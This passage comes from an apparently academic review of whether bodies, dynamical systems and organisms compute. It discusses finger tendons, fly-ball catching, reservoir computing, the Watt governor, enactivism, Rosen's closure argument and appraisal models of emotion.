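Valero-Cuevas, Yi and colleagues (2007), in *The Tendon Network of the Fingers Performs Anatomical Computation*, tested this network in the middle fingers of two cadaver hands. They glued strings to three tendons, one from the central muscle in the forearm and two from muscles at the sides of the finger, and pulled them with motors. They kept the total tension at 40 newtons while raising the ratio of side tension to central tension from 0 to 12. As the ratio rose, the division of tension between the middle bone and the fingertip bone shifted, and past a certain point the shift reversed. The researchers compare this to the switching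 function of a logic gate. A tendon that connects one muscle to one bone can only vary how hard it pulls, but in the network the balance between muscles also affects which joint receives the force. They conclude that part of the finger's controller is in its anatomy.

The experiment covered two fingers in one posture, with equal pulls on both sides. A computer model of the network reproduced the reversal, but at different ratios of tension. Dogadov, Valero-Cuevas and colleagues later built a more detailed model that included the crossing fibres between the main bands (*The Bundles of Intercrossing Fibers of the Extensor Mechanism of the Fingers*, 2025). They varied its measurements 60 times and tested it in three postures. The crossing fibres strongly affected how force travelled, and the effect depended on how bent the finger was. The full network allowed a smaller range of force combinations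 at the two bones than a model with no connections between the bands, although the range changed shape with posture. This makes it less clear that the network's main benefit is a wider choice of forces.

The tendon network is a better candidate for computation than the passive walker, because it has identifiable inputs and outputs and a rule that connects them. But railway points have these too. The position of the lever determines which track a train takes, and the function of the points is to physically guide the train onto that track. Similarly, the network's function is to straighten a joint by pulling on it, so, like the function of the tendon in a catching arm, it isn't medium-independent. Valero-Cuevas and colleagues are still right that the same change in muscle tension can have different effects at the joints depending on the state of the network. A theory of how the brain controls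 the hand has to account for this, whether or not the tendons compute.

### Catching a fly ball

When a batter hits a ball high towards a fielder, the fielder's brain might estimate the ball's speed and direction, work out where it will land and send the legs there. The Chapman strategy, named after the researcher who proposed it, makes that prediction unnecessary. It uses the height h of the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen in front of the fielder, for which *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* gives a formula that amounts to:

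h = (ball's height above the fielder's eyes) / (horizontal distance to the ball)

If h rises at a steady rate, the ball will come straight to the fielder. If the rise speeds up, the ball will pass overhead, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front.

Suppose that, without air resistance, a ball stays in the air for 3.5 seconds and lands 40 metres from the batter. For a fielder standing at the landing point, h rises steadily, from 0.43 after one second to 0.86 after two and 1.29 after three. For a fielder 5 metres too far back, the values are 0.37, 0.66 and 0.69, so the image slows down. For one 5 metres too close, they are 0.52, 1.21 and 10.3, so it speeds up. The fielder can therefore reach the ball by running forwards when the image slows down and backwards when it speeds up. Another strategy is to run sideways so that the image seems to follow a straight line. *Embodied Cognition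 is Not What you Think it is* stresses that neither strategy requires predicting where the ball will be.

There is good evidence that people run in roughly this way. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers adjusted their speed so that the image's acceleration stayed close to zero. But *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that the strategy does not explain how people judge whether they can reach a ball at all. And someone who predicted the landing point could follow much the same path as someone who used the strategy.

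Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, found a way to separate the two explanations. In their model, the fielder keeps updating a prediction from the image, the known size of the ball and the strength of gravity. At the start of the flight, the predicted time until the ball comes down is

T = (2 × s × r) / (g × θ)

where s is the ball's diameter, r is the rate at which its angle above the horizon is increasing, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle the ball takes up in the field of view. People who assume normal gravity will make a predictable mistake when gravity is different. If it is 10% stronger than they assume, a flight of 3.5 seconds should seem to need 3.85. The Chapman strategy makes no reference to gravity, so it predicts no such mistake.

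Aguado and López-Moliner tested this in virtual reality, where they could vary gravity and the size of the ball by 10% in either direction. They analysed data from 11 people, whose paths and timing fitted the predictive model well. However, the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and participants had to press a button when they thought it had come down, which may have encouraged them to predict. The ball also always landed 3 metres from where they started, much closer than many balls in a real game. The experiment is good evidence that people can use an expectation about gravity, but a fielder who can see the ball throughout its flight might rely on it less.

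On both explanations, the fielder's brain computes something. Even with the Chapman strategy, the brain must detect a change in the image's speed and convert it into a change in running speed, and it can get this wrong, for instance by making the fielder run forwards when the image speeds up. This is simpler than predicting the landing point, and it works because running changes what the fielder sees. The strategy makes that prediction unnecessary rather than transferring it to the legs.

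### Springs and soft arms as computers

There is a stronger case for computing bodies in reservoir computing, a technique that engineers developed for neural networks with feedback. Training every connection in such a network is difficult. Instead, engineers give the internal connections random strengths, leave them alone and train only the connections to the output. Physical reservoir computing replaces the network with a physical object, which can be a body or even a bucket of water. With a mesh of springs, it works as follows:

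1. An input signal drives the mesh, for example as a changing force on some of its parts.
2. The mesh moves. Its response is nonlinear, so twice the force need not produce twice the stretch. The movement also takes time to die away, so the mesh's shape depends on recent inputs as well as the present one.
3. Sensors measure the lengths of the springs, x₁, x₂ and so on.
4. The output is a weighted sum of these lengths, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
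5. In training, a standard statistical method called linear regression finds the weights that bring y closest to the desired output. The springs stay as they were.

As a simplified example, suppose the task is to square an input u, which can't be done by multiplying u by a fixed weight. The length of one spring changes by u, and that of another, which stretches less evenly, changes by u + 0.1u². Ten times the second change minus ten times the first is exactly u². With an input of 3, the springs change by 3 and 3.9, and the output is 9. The second spring produces the squared term, and the readout only has to isolate it. The readout's weights would also multiply any measurement error by ten, so noise is a serious problem. Springs can also provide memory, because those that settle at different speeds retain different amounts of the past, as leaky integrators do, and the readout can combine them.

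*Towards a Theoretical Foundation for Morphological Computation with Compliant Bodies* (Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues, 2011) sets out a theory of what such bodies can compute. Müller and Hoffmann describe the tests, in which simulated networks of masses and springs had to reproduce the behaviour of a second-order dynamical system, a tenth-order one and a Volterra series, a general mathematical form for nonlinear responses to past inputs. In later simulations, Hauser and colleagues fed the networks' output back into the springs. Networks with dozens of masses and springs then learned to produce rhythms without further input, including the movement patterns for four gaits of a four-legged robot.

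Kohei Nakajima and colleagues simulated a soft arm, modelled on an octopus's, in water and gave it the same mathematical tasks. Müller and Hoffmann report that the arm could perform them, and that the group extended the work in 2015 to a real silicone arm in a water tank. Another team simulated a structure of bars and springs and trained a readout to identify the type of ground from the structure's movements.

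Müller and Hoffmann accept that these bodies compute, because the experimenters pose an abstract problem, feed it in as a physical input and read out the result. The experimenters can also give the same body a different task by changing only the weights, which would be impossible with a passive walker. But a conventional computer usually reads out the result, and bodies of human size are slow, noisy and already in use for other things. Müller and Hoffmann considered the results proofs of concept whose practical use was still unproven.

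The silicone arm also doesn't show that octopuses compute with their arms. To establish that, researchers would have to find nerve cells that combine signals about the arm's shape in the right way and show that the animal's behaviour depends on the result. If the nerves only signal how far the arm has bent, the octopus isn't using its arm as a computer, even though an engineer could use it as one.

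The same question about who reads the answer applies to the slime mould in the maze experiments. *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2020) mentions it as an organism that people have used to compute shortest paths. This is accurate, since the researchers read the remaining tubes as a route. Horsman and colleagues, whose definition of computing requires a user, object when people decide afterwards what a system has computed, for example by saying that a soap bubble has solved an optimisation problem. Their objection does not apply to the maze experiments, because the researchers choose the problem in advance.

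On a forest floor, though, nobody sets the mould a problem or reads its tubes as a solution. The mould uses them to feed. If computing requires a reader, the same kind of growth is a computation in the laboratory but not in the forest. This position is coherent, but it means computation cannot explain how the mould finds efficient routes, since it finds them in both places.

### Three roles for the body

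Müller and Hoffmann divide the cases that others call morphological computation into bodies that make control easier, bodies that make perception easier and bodies that actually compute. They think the last group is very small and contains only reservoirs and similar systems.

They put the passive walker in the control group, along with the gecko's foot. A gecko climbs smooth walls mainly by means of van der Waals forces, weak attractions that act only when surfaces are extremely close together. Its toes carry fine hairs that split into tips less than 500 nanometres across, so the foot fits the wall closely enough for the forces to add up. Müller and Hoffmann have several reasons for denying that such bodies compute:

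- The gecko needs to stay on the wall, which is a physical result. Nobody encodes a problem in its foot or decodes an answer from it.
- The idea of "offloading" computation implies that the brain could have done the work instead. But a gecko with ordinary feet would fall off however large its brain was.
- A better body can make the controller simpler, and engineers can measure by how much. This doesn't show that the body has taken over the computing that the controller no longer does.
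- If the foot's work were computation, a conventional computer should be able to do it too. Most people who emphasise the body want to say the opposite, that the body is indispensable.

For perception, their main example is the eye of the housefly. As a fly moves forwards, nearby objects sweep across its view faster than distant ones, so it can judge distance from their speed. But an object's speed across the view also depends on its direction:

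angular speed = (v / D) × sin φ

Here v is the fly's speed, D is the distance to the object and φ is the angle between the object and the direction of flight. Suppose the fly moves at 1 metre per second and passes two objects, each half a metre away. The one directly to the side moves across its view at 2 radians per second, but the one at 30 degrees from straight ahead moves at 1 radian per second. The fly's brain doesn't have to correct for this difference, because the spacing between the light-sensitive cells in the eye is proportional to sin φ, so the cells are closer together towards the front. If the spacing is 0.02 radians at the side, it is 0.01 at 30 degrees, and both objects take a hundredth of a second to pass from one cell to the next. The same simple circuit can therefore measure how far away an object is, wherever it appears in the fly's view.

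Müller and Hoffmann agree that a computational description suits the fly's eye much better than the gecko's foot, but they do not class the eye as computing, because its task is to sense physical objects and nobody uses it to solve an abstract problem. Miłkowski finds this reason obscure. Turing's machines for breaking the Enigma code worked on both an abstract problem and a practical one, and they were certainly computing. Miłkowski also rejects the requirement that someone must use the result, since a homing missile that killed every possible user would still be computing as it flew. He therefore counts both reservoirs and sense organs like the fly's eye as parts of computing mechanisms, but he does not see them as a new kind of computation.

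But Miłkowski agrees with Müller and Hoffmann about offloading. To find a mate, a female cricket uses ears that are highly directional and respond mainly to sounds between 4 and 5 kilohertz. A robot with an ordinary microphone would have to filter out other sounds, but one with cricket-like ears wouldn't. The ears are part of the animal's information processing, but they save work because nothing has to calculate the filtering. Bodies don't automatically supply extra computing power, though. Neurons evolved to compute and muscles to move things, so Miłkowski would be surprised if muscles computed much faster than neurons.

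### The reply from the wider notion

Dodig-Crnkovic holds that all physical change is computation, including change in bodies. Her term "morphological computation" therefore covers everything in Müller and Hoffmann's three groups, as well as the growth of an organism and evolution. In her account, an organism's structure acts as a program that physical laws carry out, and running the program changes the structure. One of her examples is Turing's 1952 theory of how chemical reactions could produce the spots and stripes on animals' skins. She acknowledges that Turing did not say the chemicals were computing, but argues that from her perspective they are.

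This gives Dodig-Crnkovic an answer to the charge that computationalism ignores the body. Her conference poster, *Morphologically Computing Embodied, Embedded, Enactive, Extended Cognition*, proposes counting the computational processes in the body's material as part of cognition. *Rethinking Cognition* (2024) treats computation, like information, as relative to an agent, which can be a very simple organism, so her account does not need a user who sets problems and reads answers.

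Müller and Hoffmann raise the familiar objection that using "computing" so broadly makes the word pointless. They mention the governor of a steam engine, which controls the engine's speed without being a computer, although a computer could replace it. But they also concede that, while engineers can separate a robot's controller from its body, the two are too intertwined in animals to separate cleanly, which helps Dodig-Crnkovic's case. They describe a continuum from purely physical processes through reflexes to the brain, and say that a computational approach is less successful towards the physical end. If there is a continuum, it would be arbitrary to say that computing stops at the edge of the nervous system, and the fly's eye suggests that it doesn't.

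It doesn't follow that the gecko's foot also computes. We can write down the function that the spacing of cells in the fly's eye performs and predict what would happen without it. If the cells were evenly spaced and the circuits behind them stayed the same, an object 30 degrees from the direction of flight would seem twice as far away as one at the same distance to the side, and the fly would be slow to avoid obstacles ahead. A gecko whose toes were too coarse to touch the wall closely would fall, but the physics of adhesion already explains why.

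## The objection that mind is dynamics or self-maintenance, not computation

Some critics argue that minds work by interacting continuously with their surroundings, or by keeping a living body going, and that computation is the wrong model for either. They reject the assumption that a gecko's brain computes, which most people who deny that its foot computes still accept.

### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for a dynamical view of the mind. His main example was a device that James Watt used in the late eighteenth century to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed while the heat of the fire and the load on the engine changed. Watt attached a vertical spindle to the flywheel, with two hinged arms that each carried a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing outwards and up. A linkage connects the arms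 to the throttle valve, so they partly close it as they rise. Less steam gets through and the engine slows down. If it slows too much, the arms drop and open the valve again.

Van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor, which would work in steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If there is no difference, go back to the start. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
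4. Move the valve and go back to the start.

Watt's governor does nothing like this. The motion of its arms follows a differential equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n converts that speed into the spindle's speed, g is gravitational acceleration, l is the length of the arms and r depends on the friction in the hinges. The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity and the third is friction, which stops the arms from swinging up and down forever. A second equation relates the engine's speed to the valve setting, which depends on θ. The angle and the speed therefore continuously affect each other, which is called coupling.

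If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns steadily at 5 radians per second (about 48 turns a minute), the arms settle at 38 degrees, where the effects of spinning and gravity cancel out. At 6 radians per second they settle at 57 degrees. The arms take time to move between these angles, and the valve closes as they rise.

Van Gelder's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Representation, computation, step-by-step operation and division into parts with separate tasks usually go together, so a device with one of these features will normally have the others.
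2. The Watt governor has none of them. The way to understand it is as a dynamical system, whose quantities change together over time.
3. So a task that seems to require computation may not require it.
4. Cognition happens in real time and in constant interaction with a body and its surroundings, so it may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine.
5. Cognition may therefore be the behaviour of a dynamical system that does not compute.

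The claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems became known as the dynamical hypothesis. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, quotes van Gelder's cautious conclusion that the dynamical view is "currently viable, as far as we can now tell". Van Gelder left the question of how far the hypothesis is true to empirical research.

Some of the best evidence for it comes from studies of movement. People who wag both index fingers slowly can either move them in a mirror-image pattern or alternate them. As they speed up, the alternating pattern becomes unstable and they slip into the mirror-image one. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this with a single variable φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

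dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

In the mirror-image pattern φ is 0, and in the alternating pattern it is 180 degrees. The right side is zero in both cases, so either pattern can continue. A small disturbance of the mirror-image pattern always dies away, but one of the alternating pattern dies away only if b is more than a quarter of a. If b falls relative to a as the fingers speed up, the alternating pattern has to break down at some speed. The model contains no instructions about when each finger should move.

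It also leaves out what the nerves and muscles do. Bechtel argues in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that some dynamical models explain behaviour by showing that it follows a general law, much as Boyle's law explains the pressure of a gas. Such a model is compatible with an account of the parts and what they compute.

### Whether the arms represent the engine's speed

Bechtel argues that the governor does have representations. On his account, one state represents another if it carries information about it and some process relies on that information to do its job. The angle of the arms carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses that information. Watt added the arms because the flywheel's speed could not open or close a valve directly.

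Van Gelder had expected this reading and gave four reasons for rejecting it. One was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that these explanations rely on the idea without using the word, because no one can understand why the governor works without seeing that the arms register the speed. Van Gelder also objected that a correlation between angle and speed is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and for that reason he requires that a representation also have a user.

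Van Gelder then denied that arm angle and engine speed are even correlated, except when the engine is running steadily. When the spindle in the example above has just sped up from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms are still at 38 degrees, the angle for the old speed. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or mistaken, as most theories of representation allow. Van Gelder's main argument against representation was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, and "representation" is too simple a notion for this relationship. But Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something it also affects.

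Bechtel seems to be right, but only in a weak sense of "representation". The float in a toilet cistern would also count, because it carries information about the water level that the valve uses. Bechtel calls the governor's representations "very low-level" and does not claim that they resemble concepts or sentences. The more important consequence is that if the governor has representations but no separate steps, van Gelder is wrong to assume that representation and step-by-step operation go together.

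In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri (2020) describes the governor more elaborately, using active inference, a theory on which a system acts to reduce the errors in its predictions. As the title suggests, this does not mean that the governor really makes predictions. Baltieri recommends the framework as a mathematical tool for modelling.

### Continuous systems that compute

Eliasmith objects that van Gelder uses "computation" to mean symbol manipulation. Newell and Simon proposed that intelligence requires a physical symbol system, but they regarded such systems as only one kind of computer. Connectionists also describe their networks as computing, although van Gelder classes them as noncomputational. If computation includes more than symbol manipulation, the governor's smooth, stepless motion doesn't rule it out, since analogue computers have the same features.

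Van Gelder later accepted that dynamical systems can compute, and contrasted them only with digital computers. On his later definition, the distances between a dynamical system's states matter to its behaviour. A governor arm at 40 degrees acts on the valve in nearly the same way as one at 38 degrees. A Turing machine's symbols have no such distances between them, and changing one can send the machine into a completely different routine. The dynamical hypothesis is therefore a rival to symbolic computation but not to every form of computationalism.

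It doesn't follow that the governor is an analogue computer. A voltage proportional to the engine's speed could replace the angle of the arms if the valve responded to it correctly, so this part of the device passes the test Miłkowski applied to the thermostat. But the device as a whole is there to control steam. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, think most people would say that it simply follows the dynamics of its physical design. They add that an algorithmic governor would perform much worse.

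A system with continuous physics can also behave discretely. In 2007 Randall Beer and two colleagues used simulated evolution to produce agents with a few artificial neurons, which changed continuously according to differential equations. Each agent encountered two smells, one signalling edible food and the other inedible food, and had to open its mouth only for the edible kind. The researchers occasionally reversed the meanings of the smells, so the agent had to learn from its mistakes. When they recorded the state of a successful three-neuron agent after each smell and each reward or punishment, the states fell into separate clusters. The moves between clusters matched a finite-state automaton with two cycles, one for each meaning of the smells. Beer and colleagues warned that the automaton only summarises the agent's normal behaviour, but they said that the neurons work by implementing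 it.

The agent is both a dynamical system and, at least approximately, a symbolic one. This supports the view in *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that a categorical opposition between dynamics and computation is "deeply misguided". Van Gelder's point about time holds up better, because a description of the steps in a catch leaves out something essential if it omits how long they take. The neuroscientist Romain Brette has more recently criticised the idea of the brain as a computer on partly similar grounds.

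### The argument from coping

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith went further than van Gelder and argued that human intelligence is not computation of any kind, digital or analogue. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, states their main argument in numbered form, roughly as follows:

1. There are complex systems that nobody can model adequately by computation.
2. We cope.
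3. If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if we adequately model some of these systems, namely those in our surroundings.
4. Therefore, our brains are not computers.

A model is adequate in this sense if its errors are too small to matter for the purpose at hand. Landgrebe and Smith also require that someone could use it to build or imitate the system. They list seven features that make a system hard to model. For example, the system's parts may change over time, or it may be chaotic, so that small initial differences grow large. The weather, markets and societies are examples of such systems, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that living things generally have all seven features.

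Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument but rejects one of the reasons for it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a program running on a computer is a process in a simple, predictable system, so it can model only simple, predictable systems. Simon replies that this confuses a physical replica with a mathematical model, because a program can describe something very unlike the machine that runs it. Approximations are also sometimes good enough. The equations for several bodies attracting one another generally have no exact solution, yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away. Simon still thinks there are real limits, such as our inability to predict next month's weather in the same way.

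Simon's main objection is that "cope" has two senses. In the strong sense, we cope if we deal with complex systems as well as someone who had adequate models of them. The second premise is then false, because nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, most investors fail to beat the market, and people accidentally alienate their friends. In the weak sense, we cope if we get by as well as people actually do. The second premise is then true, but the third, which needs the strong sense, is unsupported, because people can often get by with simple rules of thumb that computers can also follow.

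This reply defeats the argument as Simon states it, but it shows only that computation could explain how we cope, not that it does. Simon sets bodily coping aside to discuss the intellectual kind, but catching a ball suggests that the same reply works for the body. Nobody can predict a fly ball's path exactly on a gusty day, but a fielder who follows the Chapman strategy doesn't have to, and so needs no model of the wind.

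In Simon's reconstruction, Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the brain is not a computer because it is too complex to model adequately, and so no computer could emulate it. Simon replies that predicting one particular brain is different from producing another example of the same kind of thing. Meteorologists cannot predict which houses a hurricane will hit next week, but they can simulate a typical hurricane. Similarly, no one could predict every decision of an artificial neural network without knowing its exact connection strengths, yet the network is certainly computing. Failure to predict a system in detail is therefore not evidence that it doesn't compute.

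### Living beings and their own norms

Enactivism is the view that cognition is the activity by which a living being maintains itself and makes sense of its surroundings. Varela introduced the approach with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The branch of enactivism concerned with life builds on Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. Thompson uses Varela's example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it, so analysing the sugar alone would not reveal that it is food. Enactivists call this relation sense-making.

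Their case against computationalism runs roughly like this:

1. A living being produces and repairs the parts that keep it going, and dies if this stops.
2. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. In this sense it sets its own norms.
3. Cognition is the regulation of behaviour by such norms.
4. A computer's norms come from its designers and users. A calculator that shows 8 for 3 + 4 is wrong by their standards, but the mistake does the calculator no harm.
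5. So cognition is not computation.

Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that the second step needs more than autopoiesis. A system either produces its own parts or doesn't, so autopoiesis distinguishes life from death but does not explain how a living thing can be doing better or worse. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to detect that it is drifting towards the limits of survival and act before it reaches them. Hunger, for example, makes an animal look for food long before it is in danger of starving.

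The idea that organisms have their own norms can also help computationalists. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define a biological function as a causal relation that is part of the closed organisation of a living system. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. The mechanistic account of computation depends on functions, and under this definition a system can have them without a designer or an outside observer.

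In *E. coli*, the methyl groups on the receptors record past concentrations, which the cell compares with present ones. If it got the comparison backwards, it would swim away from food and be worse off by its own standards. So the fourth premise is true of calculators but not of every computing mechanism, because a mechanism can compute and also serve the norms of the organism that contains it.

The argument works better against the sufficiency claim, that the right computation is enough for a mental state. A program that simulated the bacterium's comparison perfectly would not need sugar. If cognition requires having something at stake, as the third premise implies, the computation alone is not cognition. But this premise is controversial, since many computationalists would say that a system can perceive or reason without having to keep itself alive.

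### The problem of relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, offer a different reason for thinking that organisms do more than compute. Someone locked out of a house might use a neighbour's ladder, a hairpin or the cat flap, or might sit on the step and wait. Almost anything nearby could turn out to matter, and nobody could list all the possibilities in advance. A program that chooses the best option needs to have the options first. The argument can be reconstructed as follows:

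1. An algorithm can solve only a well-defined problem, in which the relevant facts and possible actions are already specified.
2. An organism's surroundings do not come with such a specification.
3. Before it can use any rules, the organism therefore has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one by picking out what is relevant to it.
4. No algorithm can fully do this, because the algorithm would need a well-defined problem of its own.
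5. All organisms do it, from bacteria to human beings, so their agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational.

In a talk on the same subject, Jaeger calls this process "beyond formalization" and attributes it to the way living beings manufacture themselves. An organism that builds its own parts can also change what it can notice and do, and therefore what matters to it.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, where "pick out what is relevant", like "cope", has two senses. If it means finding whatever matters in any situation, organisms often fail, as a moth does when it circles a lamp. If it means doing well enough in the usual conditions, evolution can specify much of what is relevant. *E. coli*, for example, has receptors for certain chemicals and cannot detect others. Human beings are much more flexible, but they also start from inherited senses, habits and what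 others have taught them. A learning system can revise such a starting point using rules that its designers did not write for the particular situation.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the revision still happens within limits fixed by those rules, whereas evolution and development produce new kinds of parts. Organisms do differ from most programs in this way. However, the fact that nobody can list the possibilities in advance is not enough to show that no algorithm could capture this difference. Programmers do not list every chess position either, because the rules generate them. It is harder to settle whether how an organism can change also follows from a fixed set of rules, such as the laws of chemistry.

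A review also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the argument relies on classical notions of computation and ignores unconventional ones. The review looks for a computational solution to the problem of relevance. But moving from symbols to continuous quantities would not be enough by itself, because a leaky integrator still responds only to the input that someone, or evolution, has connected to it. An account based on unconventional computation would have to explain how those connections change.

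### Rosen's circle of causes

Robert Rosen, the biologist whose example of a tree that anticipates frost appears in Dodig-Crnkovic's work, thought there was a mathematical proof that life is not computable. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, present Rosen's theory of the organism in three equations:

B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

In the first, A is the food and energy that a cell takes in, and B is the chemical network that results. The function f is metabolism, roughly the enzymes and cell structures that turn A into B. Enzymes wear out, so something has to make more of them. Rosen called this second function repair and wrote it as Φ (phi). But then something has to make Φ, something else has to make that, and so on without end. Rosen avoided this regress by having B, which the cell already produces, make Φ. Whatever makes the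 cell's parts is then made inside the cell. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation", where the efficient cause of a change is what brings it about, as opposed to the material that is changed.

Rosen claimed to have proved that no computable model can have this closure. The equations are certainly unusual, because B is a product in the first and a function in the third, and mathematicians normally keep functions separate from the things they apply to. The definitions are also circular, since putting the third equation into the second gives f = (B(f))(B), which defines f in terms of itself.

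Mossio, Longo and Stewart reply with the λ-calculus (lambda calculus), a notation for functions that Church invented and that can express exactly the functions a Turing machine can compute. In its type-free version, any expression can be a function, an input or a result. It also has a way of handling circular definitions, the fixed-point operator Y. For any expression M,

YM = M(YM)

so YM is a solution of the equation f = M(f). Programmers use the same principle when they define the factorial of 5 as 5 times the factorial of 4, and so on down. Circularity alone is therefore no obstacle to computation, and Mossio, Longo and Stewart conclude that a computer can simulate Rosen's closure.

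They do not claim that the computer would be alive. Rosen distinguished a simulation from a model, which must have its causes arranged like those of the thing it models. The only efficient cause in a Turing machine is the head that reads the tape, and no Turing machine built so far produces its own head. They agree that life is not computable in Rosen's strict sense of "model". Their reply establishes the simulation claim for closure but not the identity claim. They also suspect that closure leaves out something important about living things, and that a fuller definition might raise new obstacles to computation.

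In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) regard it as uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts, but say that Rosen's claim about simulation has led to much argument. By then, several critics had called his proof flawed, and his supporters had called the criticism irrelevant. One group had even argued that all autopoietic systems inherit non-computability, which would mean that thirty years of computer simulations of autopoiesis had simulated something else.

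It would be remarkable if an organism did something non-computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands observe that undecidability has been proved in mathematical models of physics but never in nature, because every such proof depends on some kind of infinity. They still think that cognitive scientists have been too quick to treat the limits of Turing machines as the limits of cognition, and that non-algorithmic possibilities deserve serious study.

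Even a successful proof would not show that brains don't compute. A factory that made all its own machine tools would also have a circular organisation, but it could still contain a computer that tracked the stock. Similarly, a whole animal's organisation might be impossible to compute while its neurons compute where a ball will land.

### Enactive computation

Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst argue that enactivists can accept computation. In 2017 they suggested that much of the enactivist hostility to it comes from treating computation and representation as inseparable. Enactivists generally deny that basic cognition consists of handling inner representations of an independent world. But if Piccinini is right that a system can compute without representing anything, enactivists can say that nervous systems compute without accepting such representations. Villalobos and Dewhurst add that autopoietic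 theory and the mechanistic account of computation both explain a system by how its parts are organised.

In a later paper, they argued that a physical Turing machine can meet some of the conditions that enactivists set for an autonomous system. One of these is operational closure, which requires a system's activities to form a loop. The machine meets it because what its head writes on the tape affects what it later reads, which in turn affects what it writes. They suggested that someone could also build a precarious Turing machine, which would fall apart if it stopped working properly. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that computers can only transform inputs from outside, but a weaker one to Thompson and Di Paolo, because an ordinary Turing machine does not build its own head or tape and does not fall apart when it halts.

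Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, also combines enactivism with a mechanistic account of computation that does not depend on meaning. He holds that describing a system as computing depends on a perspective, but that the system's causal structure limits which descriptions are allowed. This avoids having to say which functions evolution or design gave the system. However, it also makes it less clear that the organism itself does the computing, which is awkward for enactivism because it began with the organism's own point of view. Functions based on self-maintenance, like those of Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, would avoid this difficulty.

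These proposals are possible because the objections do not all target the same kind of computation. Van Gelder's argument applies only to symbolic computation, since an analogue computer can be as continuous and as closely coupled to its surroundings as a governor. The relevance argument is also directed at algorithms, although continuous systems with fixed connections face a similar problem. Rosen's claim would also cover any analogue or chemical process that computes only what a Turing machine can. Landgrebe and Smith mean to exclude every kind of computation, but their argument about coping fails even for symbolic computation. The enactivists' point about norms applies whether or not a process uses symbols, since an analogue copy of the bacterium's signalling pathway would have no more use for sugar than a digital one.

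## Emotion and mood as evaluation and learning

People often register what is good or bad for them through emotion, such as fear of a snarling dog or relief when its owner calls it back. Several research groups have built computational models of this kind of evaluation, but a common argument implies that they cannot succeed:

1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols.
2. Emotion cannot be objectively expressed in symbols.
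3. So emotion cannot be explained as computation.

In a short conference paper, *Computational Account of Emotion, an Oxymoron?*, von Haugwitz, Dodig-Crnkovic and Almér (2015) state and reject this argument. They deny the first premise because they count all information processing as computation, as Dodig-Crnkovic does in her other work. They also hold that emotion evolved before symbol manipulation.

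The reply succeeds against this argument, since analogue computers already show that computing doesn't require symbols, but it doesn't establish that emotion is computation. The paper contains no new model or experiment, and its positive case relies on other people's work on appraisal and on brain chemicals. Von Haugwitz and colleagues conclude that they have a computational description of emotion, an evolutionary reason for it and a theory of how the brain implements it, but they don't show that these parts fit together. They also say little about what emotions feel like, except that feelings differ between people much as handwriting does. This comparison may explain why people feel fear differently, but it doesn't explain why they feel anything.

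They could have challenged the second premise too, because one of the models they cite consists entirely of symbols and rules.

### Emotion as an assessment of the situation

According to appraisal theories, an emotion results from how someone assesses a situation in relation to their goals. The same rain may please a farmer and upset a couple getting married outdoors. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, built such a theory into Soar, a program that models thought by applying if-then rules to symbols in a short-term memory.

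They used the psychologist Klaus Scherer's list of sixteen dimensions of appraisal, which include how sudden an event is, whether it helps or hinders a goal, who caused it and how much control the person has. Each typical emotion occupies a region of the space these dimensions define. In rage, for example, someone else caused the event, and it was far from what the person expected. In shame, the person caused the event and fell well below their own standards.

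Marinier and colleagues illustrate the model with a task in which an agent watches two lights and has to press the matching button when one comes on. The agent notices the light, checks that this is what it expected, presses the button and predicts that the light will go off. If the experimenter has secretly disconnected the buttons, the light stays on, which contradicts a confident prediction, so the agent should be surprised. After a few more attempts, it no longer expects the button to work. A person who thought they had broken the button might then feel ashamed, while one who blamed the experimenter might get angry.

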